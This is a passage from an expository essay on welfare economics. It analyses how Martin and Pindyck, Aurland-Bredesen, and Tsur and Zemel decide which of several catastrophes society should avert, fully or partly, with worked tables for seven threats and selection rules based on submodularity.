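Each programme has its own term, which is positive whenever w exceeds τ. The WTP also does not depend on background risk, as in the two-date example. For threats whose sizes follow the power distribution, the WTP is 1 − e^(−λ/(βδ)), where λ and β are specific to that threat.

### Below 1, programmes help each other

Martin and Pindyck assume that η is at least 1, but their method also works below it. Welfare is then positive, and it is convenient to define benefits and costs as positive fractions:

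b = 1 − (1−w)^(1−η) and k = 1 − (1−τ)^(1−η)

Paying for a programme multiplies welfare by 1 − k. Averting a set of catastrophes divides it by 1 − Σb, so the score is

V = [product of (1 − k)] / (1 − Σb)

Given programme 1, adding programme 2 raises the score if (1−k₂)(1−b₁) > 1 − b₁ − b₂, which simplifies to

b₂/k₂ > 1 − b₁

The hurdle is now below 1, and each programme lowers it for the others, so the programmes are complements. Averting catastrophe 1 leaves people with more to lose from catastrophe 2, and their marginal utility falls too slowly to offset this.

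The separate test can therefore reject programmes that society should carry out. Suppose η is 0.5 and there are two identical catastrophes, each with a WTP of 40% and a cost of 42%. Both programmes fail the test, and carrying out either one alone would be equivalent to losing 3% of consumption. But society would pay 69.8% to avert both, and averting both costs only 66.4%. Carrying out both programmes is equivalent to raising consumption by 11.5%.

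The next table gives the lowest WTP at which society should add programme 2 in the earlier example, where catastrophe 1 has a WTP of 60% and programme 2 costs 10%.

| Risk aversion (η) | WTP that programme 2 needs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 36.3% |
| 4 | 47.2% |

These figures hold the WTP for catastrophe 1 fixed, although it would also change with η. Most of the evidence suggests that η is 1 or more, so it makes sense to plan for programmes being substitutes. But programmes can be complements at any η if the catastrophes would end humanity, because averting one extinction does little good if another soon follows.

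### What if costs took another form?

Multiplying costs is an assumption, and Martin and Pindyck consider two alternatives in footnotes. One is the case in which programmes slow growth instead of taking a share of consumption. If programme i cuts growth by xᵢ, the rate at which hardship shrinks becomes

R − Σa + Σ[aᵢ − (η−1)xᵢ]

where the last sum covers the programmes carried out. Each programme has its own bracket, as it did with logarithmic utility, and is worthwhile whenever xᵢ is less than aᵢ/(η−1), the most growth that society would give up for it. This is why the separate test works, at any η above 1, when benefits and costs both take the form of growth.

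Measuring the benefits in growth does not remove the interaction between programmes if the costs are still shares of consumption. At η = 2, with all seven of Martin and Pindyck's threats present, losing 2% of consumption forever is as bad as losing 0.053 percentage points of growth. With none of the threats present, it is as bad as losing 0.08 points. The same tax is then 1.51 times as costly in terms of growth, and 1.51 is also the hurdle that a further programme would face after society had averted all seven. The interaction comes from this change in the exchange rate between consumption and growth, and it disappears only if the programmes' costs are actually reductions in growth.

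Martin and Pindyck use shares of consumption partly because that is the convention in the literature. The growth version might still suit a ban on some line of research, because the main cost could be slower growth.

Costs could instead add, so that paying for several programmes leaves 1 − Στ of consumption. Martin and Pindyck think multiplication is more natural because catastrophes also multiply consumption in their model. They admit that multiplying costs makes averting a given catastrophe cheaper, in absolute terms, for a small economy than for a large one. It also makes programmes cost less together than the sum of their separate costs. Two programmes that each cost 35% of consumption take 57.75% if costs multiply and 70% if they add. Martin and Pindyck call their assumption conservative because adding the costs would make the case against averting everything even stronger.

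The small threats with a WTP of 2% and a cost of 1.5% show how much stronger the effect is. When η is above 1, the score for averting m of them becomes (1 + mB)(1 − mτ)^(η−1), and the best numbers to avert change as follows.

| Risk aversion (η) | Number to avert if costs multiply | Number to avert if costs add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of them | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |

At η = 2, society should avert only about half as many catastrophes. The change at η = 1 matters more, because programmes can no longer be tested separately there. The logarithm of 1 − Στ doesn't split into one term per programme, so Result 5 requires costs to multiply as well as utility to be logarithmic.

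Adding costs seems more realistic than multiplying them when programmes run side by side. A vaccine factory costs the same whether or not the government has also paid for border checks. Tsur and Zemel assume that costs add. In their model, society has a fixed income and consumes whatever is left after its spending on every threat. With η at 2, long-run welfare is −1 divided by the product of two quantities: the consumption that is left, and the discount rate minus the total danger from all the threats. Costs add up within the first quantity and dangers within the second, but because the two are multiplied, the value of reducing one danger still depends on what society does about the others.

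## Finding the best set, worked for seven catastrophes

Society could find the best set of programmes by calculating the score V for every combination and choosing the highest. With N programmes there are 2^N combinations, or 128 for seven programmes and about a million for twenty. A computer can score a million combinations in seconds, so this works for any list of catastrophes that a government is likely to draw up. But the search doesn't show why each programme is in the best set, or how close an excluded programme came to being included. A few rules shorten the search, and a test derived from the hurdle often makes it possible to find the best set by hand.

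### Rules for dropping and keeping programmes

Martin and Pindyck's Result 3 rules out any programme whose WTP is no higher than its cost, whatever else society does. The hurdle for a programme is 1 when society does nothing else and rises with every other programme, so a programme that fails to clear it alone will also fail alongside others. The separate test can therefore wrongly accept a programme but never wrongly reject one. This depends on η being at least 1, since programmes are complements below that.

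Result 4 helps to decide which programmes to keep. If at least one catastrophe has a WTP above its cost, society should avert something, because averting that catastrophe alone scores more than 1. Society need not avert that particular one, since another set may score higher. If the best set includes one programme, it also includes any other programme with a higher WTP and a lower cost, because otherwise society could raise the score by swapping the worse programme for the better one. A programme with both the highest WTP and the lowest cost on the list therefore always belongs in the best set, as long as its WTP exceeds its cost.

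The last part of Result 4 considers what happens as risk aversion, η, becomes very high while every WTP and cost stays fixed. The largest B in any set becomes so much larger than the rest that the other programmes add almost nothing to the total benefit, but society still has to pay for them. Society should therefore avert exactly one catastrophe, the one with the highest value of (1−τ)/(1−w). This result has limited practical use because in the full model WTP changes with η, and expected welfare stops being finite if η is high enough.

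Martin and Pindyck found it hard to go further than this. In one experiment, they drew random WTPs and costs for eight catastrophes, all between 0 and 50% of consumption, and found the best set at different levels of η. When η is 5, society should avert only a single "doomsday" catastrophe. When η is 4, it should avert two others instead, and when η is 3, it should avert three, again excluding the doomsday one. At lower values of η, the best set includes the doomsday catastrophe again.

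Raising the value of one programme can also make another no longer worth carrying out. In an example with η at 2, three programmes cost 20%, 10% and 5% of consumption. The WTP is fixed at 50% for the 10% programme and 20% for the 5% programme, while the WTP for the 20% programme varies. Society should carry out only the two cheaper programmes until the WTP for the 20% programme reaches 36%. (Martin and Pindyck put this point at 30%, but their formula gives 36%.) Between 36% and 73%, society should carry out all three. Above 73% the 5% programme drops out, although its own cost and WTP have not changed, and above 89% the 10% programme drops out too.

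### Why taking the best programme first fails

Martin and Pindyck show that dealing with the most serious catastrophe first and then deciding about the others can go wrong even with only three catastrophes. In their example, η is 2. Society would pay 50% of consumption to avert catastrophe 1, which would cost 33%, and 37.5% to avert catastrophe 2, which would cost 20%. Catastrophe 3 is identical to catastrophe 2. In welfare terms, K is 0.5 and B is 1 for catastrophe 1, and K is 0.25 and B is 0.6 for each of the others.

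| Society averts | Score V |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| Catastrophe 2 | 1.28 |
| Catastrophe 1 | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Catastrophes 1 and 2 | 1.39 |
| Catastrophes 2 and 3 | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one catastrophe, it should choose catastrophe 1. A planner who starts there and adds one programme at a time will next avert catastrophe 2, which raises the score to 1.39. Averting catastrophe 3 as well would lower the score to 1.37, so the planner stops at catastrophes 1 and 2. But the best set is catastrophes 2 and 3, and averting those instead would be worth another 1.5% of consumption forever.

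Averting catastrophes 2 and 3 together costs 36% of consumption, slightly more than averting catastrophe 1 alone, but it brings a total B of 1.2 instead of 1. The planner misses this option by comparing single programmes at the start and never reconsidering the first choice. Checking whether to drop a programme wouldn't help, because dropping the programme for catastrophe 1 from the pair lowers the score to 1.28. The planner has to replace catastrophe 1 with catastrophe 3 in a single step.

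In their conclusion, Martin and Pindyck describe the faulty method as starting with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, but that method would succeed here. The ratio B/K is 2.4 for catastrophes 2 and 3 and 2 for catastrophe 1, so the planner would choose the right pair and then find that catastrophe 1 is below its hurdle of 2.2.

Starting with the highest ratio can fail too, as numbers from one of their footnotes show. The first programme has a B of 8 and a K of 0.4, for a ratio of 20. The second has a B of 36 and a K of 4, for a ratio of 9. If η is 4, these figures correspond to WTPs of 52% and 70% and costs of 11% and 42%. Carrying out only the first programme scores 6.43, and adding the second leaves the score unchanged. Carrying out only the second scores 7.40, which is worth 4.8% more consumption. The first programme has the higher ratio but is small, and once it is carried out, adding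 the larger one brings no net gain.

### A test that works by hand

Both shortcuts fail because each programme's hurdle depends on the rest of the set, which is still unknown. But the planner knows how high and how low each hurdle could be.

The hurdle for a programme's B/K is at most 1 plus the sum of the B's of all the other programmes on the list. A programme whose B/K exceeds this maximum improves any set it joins, so it must be in the best set.

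Once the planner has admitted some programmes in this way, the hurdle for the rest can't be lower than 1 plus the B's already admitted. A programme that falls short of this lowest hurdle would worsen any set that includes the admitted programmes, so the best set leaves it out. The whole procedure, for η above 1, is:

1. Drop every programme whose WTP is no higher than its cost.
2. Admit every programme whose B/K is above 1 plus the B's of all the others still on the list.
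3. Reject every programme whose B/K is below 1 plus the B's already admitted.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 without the rejected programmes, since each rejection lowers the highest possible hurdle for the others.
5. If any programmes are still undecided when this stops making progress, calculate V for each combination of them alongside the admitted ones.

The test works because each programme adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one, a property called submodularity. *Fast Semidifferential-based Submodular Function Optimization* (Iyer, Jegelka and Bilmes, 2013) gives log(1 + a sum of weights) as an example of a submodular function, and the benefit part of log V has that form. Subtracting a fixed cost for each programme doesn't change the property.

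*A Multilevel Search Algorithm for the Maximization of Submodular Functions* (Goldengorin and Ghosh, 2004) uses the same two rules in general form. The method tracks which items are certainly in the best set and which might be. It discards an item if adding it to the certain items wouldn't raise the score, and keeps an item if removing it from the certain and possible items together wouldn't raise the score. *The maximization of submodular functions* (Goldengorin, Tijssen and Tso) traces the rules for excluding items to earlier Russian work by Cherenin.

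The rules don't always identify the best set. In the example with three catastrophes, they admit no programme, because catastrophe 1 has a B/K of 2, below its highest possible hurdle of 2.2, and the others each have a B/K of 2.4, below their highest possible hurdle of 2.6. With no programme admitted, the lowest possible hurdle is still 1. All three programmes exceed it, so the rules can't reject any either, and the planner has to compare all eight sets.

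This could be slow for a long list. Iyer and colleagues note that maximising submodular functions is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Martin and Pindyck's score depends on only two totals, one for benefits and one for costs, so maximising it may be easier than the general problem. When the rules stall, Goldengorin and Ghosh split the problem into two versions, one that includes some undecided item and one that excludes it, and apply the rules again to each. With rules that also look several items ahead, they solved problems of a different kind with 500 items in under ten minutes on an ordinary personal computer of the time.

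### Seven catastrophes and where the numbers come from

Martin and Pindyck apply their method to seven threats, using figures they describe as speculative and largely illustrative. The average loss in this table is the share of consumption that a typical catastrophe of each type destroys. For the mega-virus and nuclear terrorism, it includes an allowance for deaths.

| Catastrophe | Arrival rate (λ) | β | Average loss | Cost (τ) |
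|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 5 | 17% | 2% |
| Climate | 0.004 | 4 | 20% | 4% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 17 | 5.6% | 3% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 32 | 3% | 3% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 100 | 1% | 2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 100 | 1% | 1% |

Only the figures for floods, storms and earthquakes come from a large body of data. Eduardo Cavallo and colleagues studied natural disasters in 196 countries between 1970 and 2008. There were 2,597, or about one per country every three years. Roughly half were floods, 40% were storms and 10% were earthquakes, which gives the three arrival rates.

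The average loss of 1% is less secure. According to Martin and Pindyck, Cavallo and colleagues found a statistically significant effect on GDP only for the deadliest 1% of disasters, which left GDP 28% lower after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Disasters at the 75th percentile appeared to reduce GDP by 5 to 10%, but that could have been chance. Martin and Pindyck assume that anything smaller did no lasting damage and settle on an average of 1%. Under their own assumptions the average should be higher, because if a quarter of disasters each reduce GDP by at least 5%, the average loss is at least 1.25%. The power distribution also fits these disasters badly. With a β of 100, the chance that a flood destroys 28% of consumption is less than one in a trillion, whereas in the data roughly one disaster in a hundred seems to be that bad.

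For climate, the catastrophe is a rise in global temperature of about 5 to 7°C. Martin and Pindyck cite an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summary of 22 studies, which put the chance of this by the end of the century at around 5 to 10%, and Martin Weitzman, who argues for 10% or more. They say they use the pessimistic end of the range, but their assumed 20% chance within 50 or 60 years is well beyond it, since the same arrival rate implies a chance of nearly 30% by 2100. A 10% chance by 2100 would correspond to a λ of about 0.0012, less than a third of theirs. The average loss of 20% is the middle of published estimates of 10 to 30% of world GDP.

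The arrival rate for nuclear terrorism is an average of two different opinions. In 2004 Graham Allison put the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city in the next ten years at about 50%, which implies a λ of 0.07. Other writers put it at about 5%, which implies 0.005. Martin and Pindyck take the midpoint and round it up to 0.04, although Allison's ten years had passed without an attack by the time they published. If the lower estimate is right, society would pay 1.1% of consumption to avert nuclear terrorism when η is 2 and 1.6% when η is 4, so a programme costing 3% would fail even the separate test. The size of the loss is also a judgement, combining a million American deaths, treated as equal to a 1.5% fall in consumption, with a further 4% fall from disrupted trade and the expense of preventing more attacks.

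Martin and Pindyck assume bioterrorism is as likely as nuclear terrorism and costs as much to avert. They think an attack would probably not kill many people, and that most of the damage would come from panic and lost trade, which they put at 3% of consumption. The mega-virus figures are the ones already used for a pandemic like that of 1918.

The costs are the weakest part of the table. Climate is the only threat for which Martin and Pindyck derive the cost from published estimates, and even there they had to extrapolate. Estimates of the cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, ranged from 1 to 3% of GDP. Martin and Pindyck take 2% and double it, assuming that holding greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million would be twice as expensive. They know of no estimates for averting a mega-virus, so they guess 2%. The money would go to systems for finding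 and isolating infected travellers and a large factory ready to produce new vaccines. The 3% for nuclear terrorism would pay for more intelligence work and for inspecting every shipping container that enters the United States. The 2% for storms would pay for moving houses away from coasts, strengthening buildings and burying power lines. Earthquakes get 1% because many buildings in danger zones can already withstand them.

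The rows of the table also describe different societies. The flood figures are for an average country, the nuclear deaths are a share of the American population, and the pandemic deaths are a share of the world's. Martin and Pindyck also leave out nuclear war, asteroids and several other threats. Including them would raise every WTP because they would add to the background risk.

### The best set when η is 2

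All seven programmes pass the separate test when η is 2, although earthquakes pass only narrowly, with a WTP of 1.1% and a cost of 1%. Result 3 therefore rules out none of the 128 possible sets. Applying dominance to every pair of programmes leaves only 20 sets, if the rule also covers programmes that cost the same but have different WTPs. For example, any set that includes climate must also include the mega-virus, nuclear terrorism, floods and storms, because each has a higher WTP and a lower cost than climate.

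The test based on B/K needs no list of sets. The last column of the next table is 1 plus the sum of the B's of the other six programmes. The ratios come from unrounded figures.

| Catastrophe | WTP (w) | B | K | B/K | Highest possible hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 15.9% | 0.189 | 0.020 | 9.27 | 1.32 |
| Floods | 6.1% | 0.065 | 0.020 | 3.18 | 1.45 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 0.095 | 0.031 | 3.06 | 1.42 |
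| Storms | 5.1% | 0.053 | 0.020 | 2.62 | 1.46 |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 0.049 | 0.031 | 1.58 | 1.46 |
| Climate | 4.8% | 0.050 | 0.042 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.13 | 1.50 |

The first five programmes clear their highest possible hurdles, so all five belong in the best set. Their B's add up to 0.45, which makes the hurdle for climate and earthquakes at least 1.45. Neither reaches it, so society should leave both out. Martin and Pindyck report the same answer. The five programmes together cost 11.4% of consumption and score 1.285. Adding earthquakes would lower the score to 1.282, and adding climate instead would lower it to 1.276.

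The screen settles this case easily because the seven B's add up to only 0.51. The hurdle must lie between 1 and about 1.5, so only programmes with a B/K in that range were in doubt.

The best set includes bioterrorism but not climate, even though their WTPs are almost the same. This is because averting a climate catastrophe costs 4%, while averting bioterrorism costs 3%.

### The best set when η is 4

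With η at 4, every programme again passes the separate test, and most pass by a wide margin. The hurdles are much higher too.

| Catastrophe | WTP (w) | B | K | B/K | Highest possible hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 30.9% | 2.030 | 0.062 | 32.50 | 3.38 |
| Climate | 18.0% | 0.812 | 0.130 | 6.23 | 4.60 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 14.1% | 0.580 | 0.096 | 6.06 | 4.83 |
| Floods | 9.6% | 0.356 | 0.062 | 5.70 | 5.06 |
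| Storms | 8.2% | 0.293 | 0.062 | 4.69 | 5.12 |
| Bioterrorism | 7.9% | 0.280 | 0.096 | 2.93 | 5.13 |
| Earthquakes | 2.0% | 0.063 | 0.031 | 2.05 | 5.35 |

The mega-virus, climate, nuclear terrorism and floods clear their highest possible hurdles. Their B's add up to 3.78, so the hurdle for the other three is at least 4.78, and the best set leaves out storms, bioterrorism and earthquakes. Averting the mega-virus alone would raise the hurdle to 3.03, which is enough to exclude bioterrorism and earthquakes.

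These programmes fail because averting the catastrophes in the best set makes them worth much less. The next table compares what society would pay for each excluded programme on its own with what it would pay, as a share of its remaining consumption, after averting those catastrophes.

| Excluded programme | η | WTP on its own | WTP after the best set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 2 | 4.8% | 3.4% | 4% |
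| Earthquakes | 2 | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Storms | 4 | 8.2% | 1.96% | 2% |
| Bioterrorism | 4 | 7.9% | 1.9% | 3% |
| Earthquakes | 4 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 1% |

At η = 4, the WTP to avert storms falls from four times the cost to just below it. Society should reject the storm programme at a cost of 2% and accept it at 1.95%. Since 2% is a round number that Martin and Pindyck assumed, we can't really tell from the model whether storms belong in the set. Including them by mistake would cost society only about 0.04% of consumption, so the answer doesn't matter much. Storms would qualify if the average loss from natural disasters were raised to 1.25%. Bioterrorism and earthquakes are much further from qualifying.

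### Why climate enters when η rises

When η rises from 2 to 4, climate goes from being rejected to having the second-highest B/K. Martin and Pindyck explain that a climate catastrophe is rarer but more severe than bioterrorism, and that high risk aversion gives much more weight to severe losses.

In the model, a catastrophe raises hardship, the average of C^(1−η), by (η−1)/(β+1−η) on average. As η rises from 2 to 4, this increase grows ninefold for climate (from a third to 3), sixfold for the mega-virus, and between three- and three-and-a-half-fold for each of the other five threats. The scaled cost K of every programme also roughly triples, so for most threats the harm grows little faster than the cost of averting them.

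A higher η also strengthens the effect of background risk, which multiplies every B by a further 1.8. The combined effect raises B/K from 1.6 to 2.9 for bioterrorism and from 1.2 to 6.2 for climate. But the B's of the other programmes have also grown, so much that adding another programme is worthwhile only if its ratio is more than 4. Of these two, only climate meets that threshold.

The ninefold increase comes mostly from the worst outcomes. With a β of 4, one climate catastrophe in 16 destroys more than half of consumption, and these account for 31% of the expected harm when η is 2 and 65% when η is 4. One in 10,000 destroys more than nine tenths, and these account for 0.4% of the expected harm when η is 2 and 13% when η is 4. Martin and Pindyck derived β only from the average loss, so they had no separate estimate of how often these extreme outcomes happen.

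If every climate catastrophe destroyed exactly 20% of consumption, B/K for climate at η = 4 would be 1.3, below the hurdle of 2.3 set by the mega-virus alone. Society should then leave climate out, as it should at η = 2. It should also leave climate out if the loss distribution stays as it is and λ falls to 0.0012, the rate that matches a 10% chance by 2100. Climate therefore belongs in the best set at η = 4 only if its losses have a fat tail and its arrival rate is about three times what most of the cited studies support.

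## Reducing risks partly and over time

Martin and Pindyck assume that each programme on their list of seven threats removes its threat completely, which few real programmes could do. Inspecting every shipping container might stop some nuclear attacks, but it would not stop an attack with a bomb built inside the country. The model can include partial programmes with little change. Deciding how far to reduce each risk is harder, and harder still when the danger builds up over years and responds slowly to efforts to reduce it.

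### What part of a risk is worth

Each threat adds an amount a to the sum Σa, and a is proportional to the arrival rate λ. Cutting λ by a share p therefore takes pa out of the sum instead of a. The denominator R − Σa describes the world before any programme, so it stays the same, and the scaled benefit is pB. Martin and Pindyck call this Result 6. In terms of consumption, the WTP for a cut of p is

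w(p) = 1 − (1 + pB)^(−1/(η−1))

They justify it by splitting one threat into two. If each attack has a chance p of being the kind that inspectors would catch, the attacks they would catch and those they would miss behave like two independent threats, with arrival rates pλ and (1−p)λ. A programme that stops a share p of attacks can then be treated as one that completely averts the first threat and leaves the second as background risk.

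All the earlier rules therefore still apply. Suppose η is 2, and the 3% that Martin and Pindyck allow for preventing nuclear terrorism pays for only a partial reduction in attacks. By their formulas, the programme still belongs in the best set if it stops more than about 44% of them.

Halving a risk is worth more than half as much as removing it. The next table applies the formula to the mega-virus, with the six other threats present.

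| Risk aversion (η) | WTP to remove the risk | WTP to halve it | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1% | 9.5% | 52% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 8.6% | 54% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 10.2% | 57% |
| 4 | 30.9% | 20.8% | 67% |

At η = 1, the excess comes only from compounding, since giving up 9.5% of consumption and then 9.5% of the remainder comes to 18.1%. At higher values of η, background risk adds to the excess, because each half of a threat raises the WTP to avert the other, just as two separate threats do.

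Result 6 is about making catastrophes rarer, but a also depends on their severity, and making them milder can do more. Halving the average loss from the mega-virus means raising β from 5 to 11. By the formula for a, this removes 60% of the virus's contribution to Σa if η is 2 and 75% if η is 4. Halving the arrival rate removes 50% in both cases. Reducing severity does more because it makes extreme pandemics, which account for much of the harm, far less common.

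### How far to reduce each risk

If society can choose any cut between 0 and 1 for each risk, it should maximise

log(1 + ΣpB) − Σk(p)

where k(p) is log(1 + K(p)), the cost in welfare terms of cutting that risk by p. Write X for 1 + ΣpB, with the sum covering every risk on the list. Cutting risk j slightly further raises the first term at the rate B_j/X and raises its cost at the rate k_j′(p_j). The best policy depends on how costs rise as the cut gets deeper.

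Suppose that the first small cut in any risk costs almost nothing and that removing the last of it is impossibly expensive. Society should then reduce every risk, and stop cutting each one when B_j/k_j′(p_j) has fallen to X. An analyst who considered each risk separately would keep cutting until the extra scaled cost K_j′(p_j) had risen to B_j. Martin and Pindyck show that B_j is still above K_j′(p_j) at the optimum, so considering the risks together means cutting each one less.

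Their benchmark case assumes that cutting a risk by p and then by q costs the same as cutting it by p + q in one go. They imagine a deadly virus that might come from goats or from chimpanzees, with separate research programmes for each. The assumption forces the cost to take the form

1 − τ(p) = (1 − τ)^p

where τ is the cost of removing the risk entirely. Then k(p) is simply p × k, with k equal to log(1+K). Each further cut costs as much in welfare terms as the one before.

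The net gain from cutting risk j slightly further is now B_j/X − k_j. Society should keep cutting until the risk is gone if B_j/k_j is above X, and should not cut it at all if B_j/k_j is below X. Stopping partway makes sense only if B_j/k_j equals X. Since X is the same for every risk, two risks could both meet that condition only if their ratios were identical. Otherwise, society should partly reduce at most one risk and either remove or ignore each of the others.

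This also makes the best policy easy to find. Rank the risks by B/k and remove them in that order, adding each B to X. Eventually X reaches the ratio of the next risk on the list, either between two risks or partway through one. If it happens partway through, the right cut for that risk is

p = 1/k − (1 + S)/B

where S is the sum of the B's of the risks already removed. With nothing else removed, the formula is the same as the one for the best number of identical small programmes, because a divisible programme is in effect a long list of small ones.

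For the seven catastrophes, the rule changes one result at η = 4 and none at η = 2. At η = 4, the all-or-nothing choice narrowly excluded storms. With partial reduction, the four better programmes raise X to 4.78, and the B/k for storms is just above that, at 4.84. Society should therefore cut the storm risk by 19% and then stop.

### A case where partial reduction reverses the choice

Taking the highest ratio first can fail when programmes are all-or-nothing, as in the example with B's of 8 and 36. The answer changes if partial cuts are allowed. The costs K are 0.4 and 4, so k is 0.336 for catastrophe 1 and 1.609 for catastrophe 2. The ratios B/k are then 23.8 and 22.4, which puts catastrophe 1 first by a small margin.

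Removing catastrophe 1 raises X to 9. Catastrophe 2 has a ratio well above that, so society should start cutting it too. Removing it entirely would raise X to 45, far above 22.4, so society should stop partway, at

p = 1/1.609 − 9/36 = 0.371

| Policy | Score V |
|---|---|
| Remove catastrophe 1 only | 6.43 |
| Remove both | 6.43 |
| Remove catastrophe 2 only | 7.40 |
| Cut catastrophe 2 by 59%, ignore catastrophe 1 | 8.60 |
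| Remove catastrophe 1, cut catastrophe 2 by 37% | 8.79 |

Society should remove catastrophe 2 and leave catastrophe 1 alone if it must remove each catastrophe entirely or not at all. If it can reduce a catastrophe partly, it should instead remove catastrophe 1 and leave most of catastrophe 2 in place. If η is 4, the change is worth a permanent 5.9% increase in consumption.

The fourth row of the table shows that scaling back the programme against catastrophe 2, while doing nothing about catastrophe 1, achieves most of that gain. Removing catastrophe 2 entirely costs 42% of consumption, and the last part of that spending adds little because the earlier part has already made people much less poor. A planner should therefore check whether a large programme could be made smaller before rejecting a small one that it has crowded out.

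The rule that at most one risk should be partly reduced depends on the benchmark costs. Suppose instead that cutting a risk by a fraction p costs pτ of consumption, so that half the cut costs half as much. Paying for each further cut then lowers welfare by more than paying for the last, so it can be right to reduce several risks partly. In the three-catastrophe example where taking the best programme first failed, these costs mean that society should cut the risk of catastrophe 1 by half and the risk of each of the others by five-sixths. This is worth 2.8% more consumption than the best all-or-nothing choice.

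### Bounds that need less information

Solving for every cut together requires figures for every risk. Kine Josefine Aurland-Bredesen (2020), in *The Benefit-Cost Ratio as a Decision Criteria When Managing Catastrophes*, developed a method that can often settle the decision about one risk without the others' costs. She uses the costs just described, pτ for a cut of p, and lets the costs of different programmes multiply. The best cut in risk i, given the cuts in the others, is then

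p_i = (1/η) × [1/τ_i − (η−1)(1 + S)/B_i]

where S is now the sum of pB over the other risks. A result of 1 or more means that society should remove the risk, and a result of 0 or less means that it should leave the risk alone.

The more society does about the other risks, the larger S is and the smaller the best cut in risk i. The upper bound on the cut therefore assumes that all the other threats remain, so S is zero, and the lower bound assumes that society removes them all. Risk i is the only threat in the second case, so an analyst can calculate the lower bound from that risk's own figures, plus growth, discounting and η. The upper bound also requires the total background risk, but not the cost of reducing any of it.

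Aurland-Bredesen draws three propositions from these bounds, all for η above 1:

- If society should remove or reduce a risk when it is the only one, it should also do so when there are others.
- If society should do nothing about a risk even with all the other threats present, it should do nothing about it when only some of them are.
- If one risk has a higher upper bound and a higher lower bound than every other, and is worth removing, society should deal with it first.

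Under the third proposition, a planner can work in sequence in some cases, although doing so can go badly wrong in general. The proposition holds because the best cut changes linearly with X. If a risk should get the deeper cut at both ends of the possible range of X, it should also get the deeper cut everywhere in between. In the example with three catastrophes, catastrophe 1 has the highest lower bound but not the highest upper bound, so the proposition does not apply.

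The bounds tighten as society decides which risks to remove. Those risks no longer count as background risk for the rest, so the upper bounds on the rest fall. With Martin and Pindyck's seven threats and η at 2, the lower bounds are above 1 for the mega-virus, floods, storms, nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, so society should remove all five. For climate, Aurland-Bredesen's formulas give a lower bound of −2 and an upper bound of 2.6, which rule out no option. Taking the five risks out of the background lowers the upper bound to −1.9, so climate is rejected. Earthquakes are rejected for the same reason.

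At η = 4, she again agrees with Martin and Pindyck on which catastrophes society should avert. For storms, her formula gives a cut of 27% after updating, compared with 19% at the benchmark costs. Under both cost assumptions, society should reduce the storm risk somewhat but not remove it.

The method works poorly when a risk's lower bound is at or below 0 and its upper bound is well above 0. If it cannot settle any risk at the start, it cannot update the bounds. Even when the lower bounds are positive, they may show only that society should reduce each risk by some amount. In the example with three catastrophes, the bounds are 40% and 100% for catastrophe 1 and 33% and 167% for each of the others, so society should reduce all three risks, but finding the right amounts takes the full calculation.

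Aurland-Bredesen estimates that the first two propositions give some guidance for 90% of the possible combinations of WTP and cost when risk aversion is low, and for 76% when it is high. These percentages weight all combinations equally, including programmes that cost most of a society's consumption, and include cases in which the only guidance is to do something.

She advises policymakers that any project that passes a cost-benefit test improves welfare. This advice is safe to follow for a project that passes when its target is treated as the only threat, but a project that passes only because of background risk may be worth carrying out alone and still do harm alongside others.

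### When danger builds up

The analysis so far assumes that society chooses a level of danger once and reaches it immediately. In Tsur and Zemel's 2017 model, the danger depends on a stock that accumulates, and society can adjust its effort at every moment. Their main example is a stock of pollution, P, such as greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. The catastrophe's arrival rate rises in proportion to P. For disease, the stock could instead be medical knowledge, which lowers the danger as it grows.

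In their working paper's numerical example, society has a fixed income of 1. Each source of pollution adds 0.5 to its stock every year unless society spends to prevent it. Each unit of income spent prevents one unit of pollution, and 1% of the stock decays naturally each year. If society spends nothing on a source, its stock settles at 50. If society spends 0.4 a year, emissions fall to 0.1 and the stock settles at 10, where decay balances emissions.

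These changes are slow. If society raised its effort from 0 to 0.4 at once and kept it there, the stock would take 69 years to fall from 50 to 30. Tsur and Zemel work out where effort and pollution should settle in the long run, but not how quickly society should get there.

Each threat contributes a danger of D × P, which plays the same role as *a* in the 2015 model. The damage parameter D combines how strongly pollution raises the arrival rate with how much each catastrophe worsens welfare. The discount rate is 3%, η is 2, and income doesn't grow. If everything stays constant forever, welfare is −1/(cr), where c is the income left for consumption and r is 0.03 minus the total danger.

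To find the best long-run effort, compare the cost of giving up a little more consumption with the value of having a little less pollution. With η at 2, giving up one unit of consumption costs 1/c². Having one unit less pollution is worth

(Dc − 0.01r)/(cr)²

The term 0.01r appears because a smaller stock loses less to natural decay, so society has to make more effort to hold it down. Setting the cost equal to the value and simplifying gives

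r(r + 0.01) = Dc

If the right-hand side is larger, society should make more effort. If the left-hand side is larger, it should make less.

If there is only one threat, society should ignore it when D is below about 0.0003 and eliminate the pollution when D is 0.0024 or more. Between those values, it should hold the stock at an intermediate level. At D = 0.001, that level is 10, which takes 40% of income.

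### A second threat can raise or lower effort

If society makes the same effort against a second, identical source of danger, both the total danger and the spending double. Tsur and Zemel identify two opposing effects. The hazard effect favours more effort because greater danger makes each reduction more valuable, whereas the consumption effect favours less because people already paying for two programmes have less income left and are more reluctant to give up each further unit.

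At D = 0.001 the two effects cancel exactly. With one threat and effort of 0.4, r is 0.02 and consumption is 0.6. With two threats and effort of 0.4 against each, r is 0.01 and consumption is 0.2. Both sides of the condition fall from 0.0006 to 0.0002, so the right effort per threat is 0.4 in both cases.

In the next table, the rows for 0.001 and 0.01 use the working paper's examples, and the others follow from its formulas.

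| Damage (D) | Effort with one threat | Effort per threat with two | Consumption with one threat | Consumption with two |
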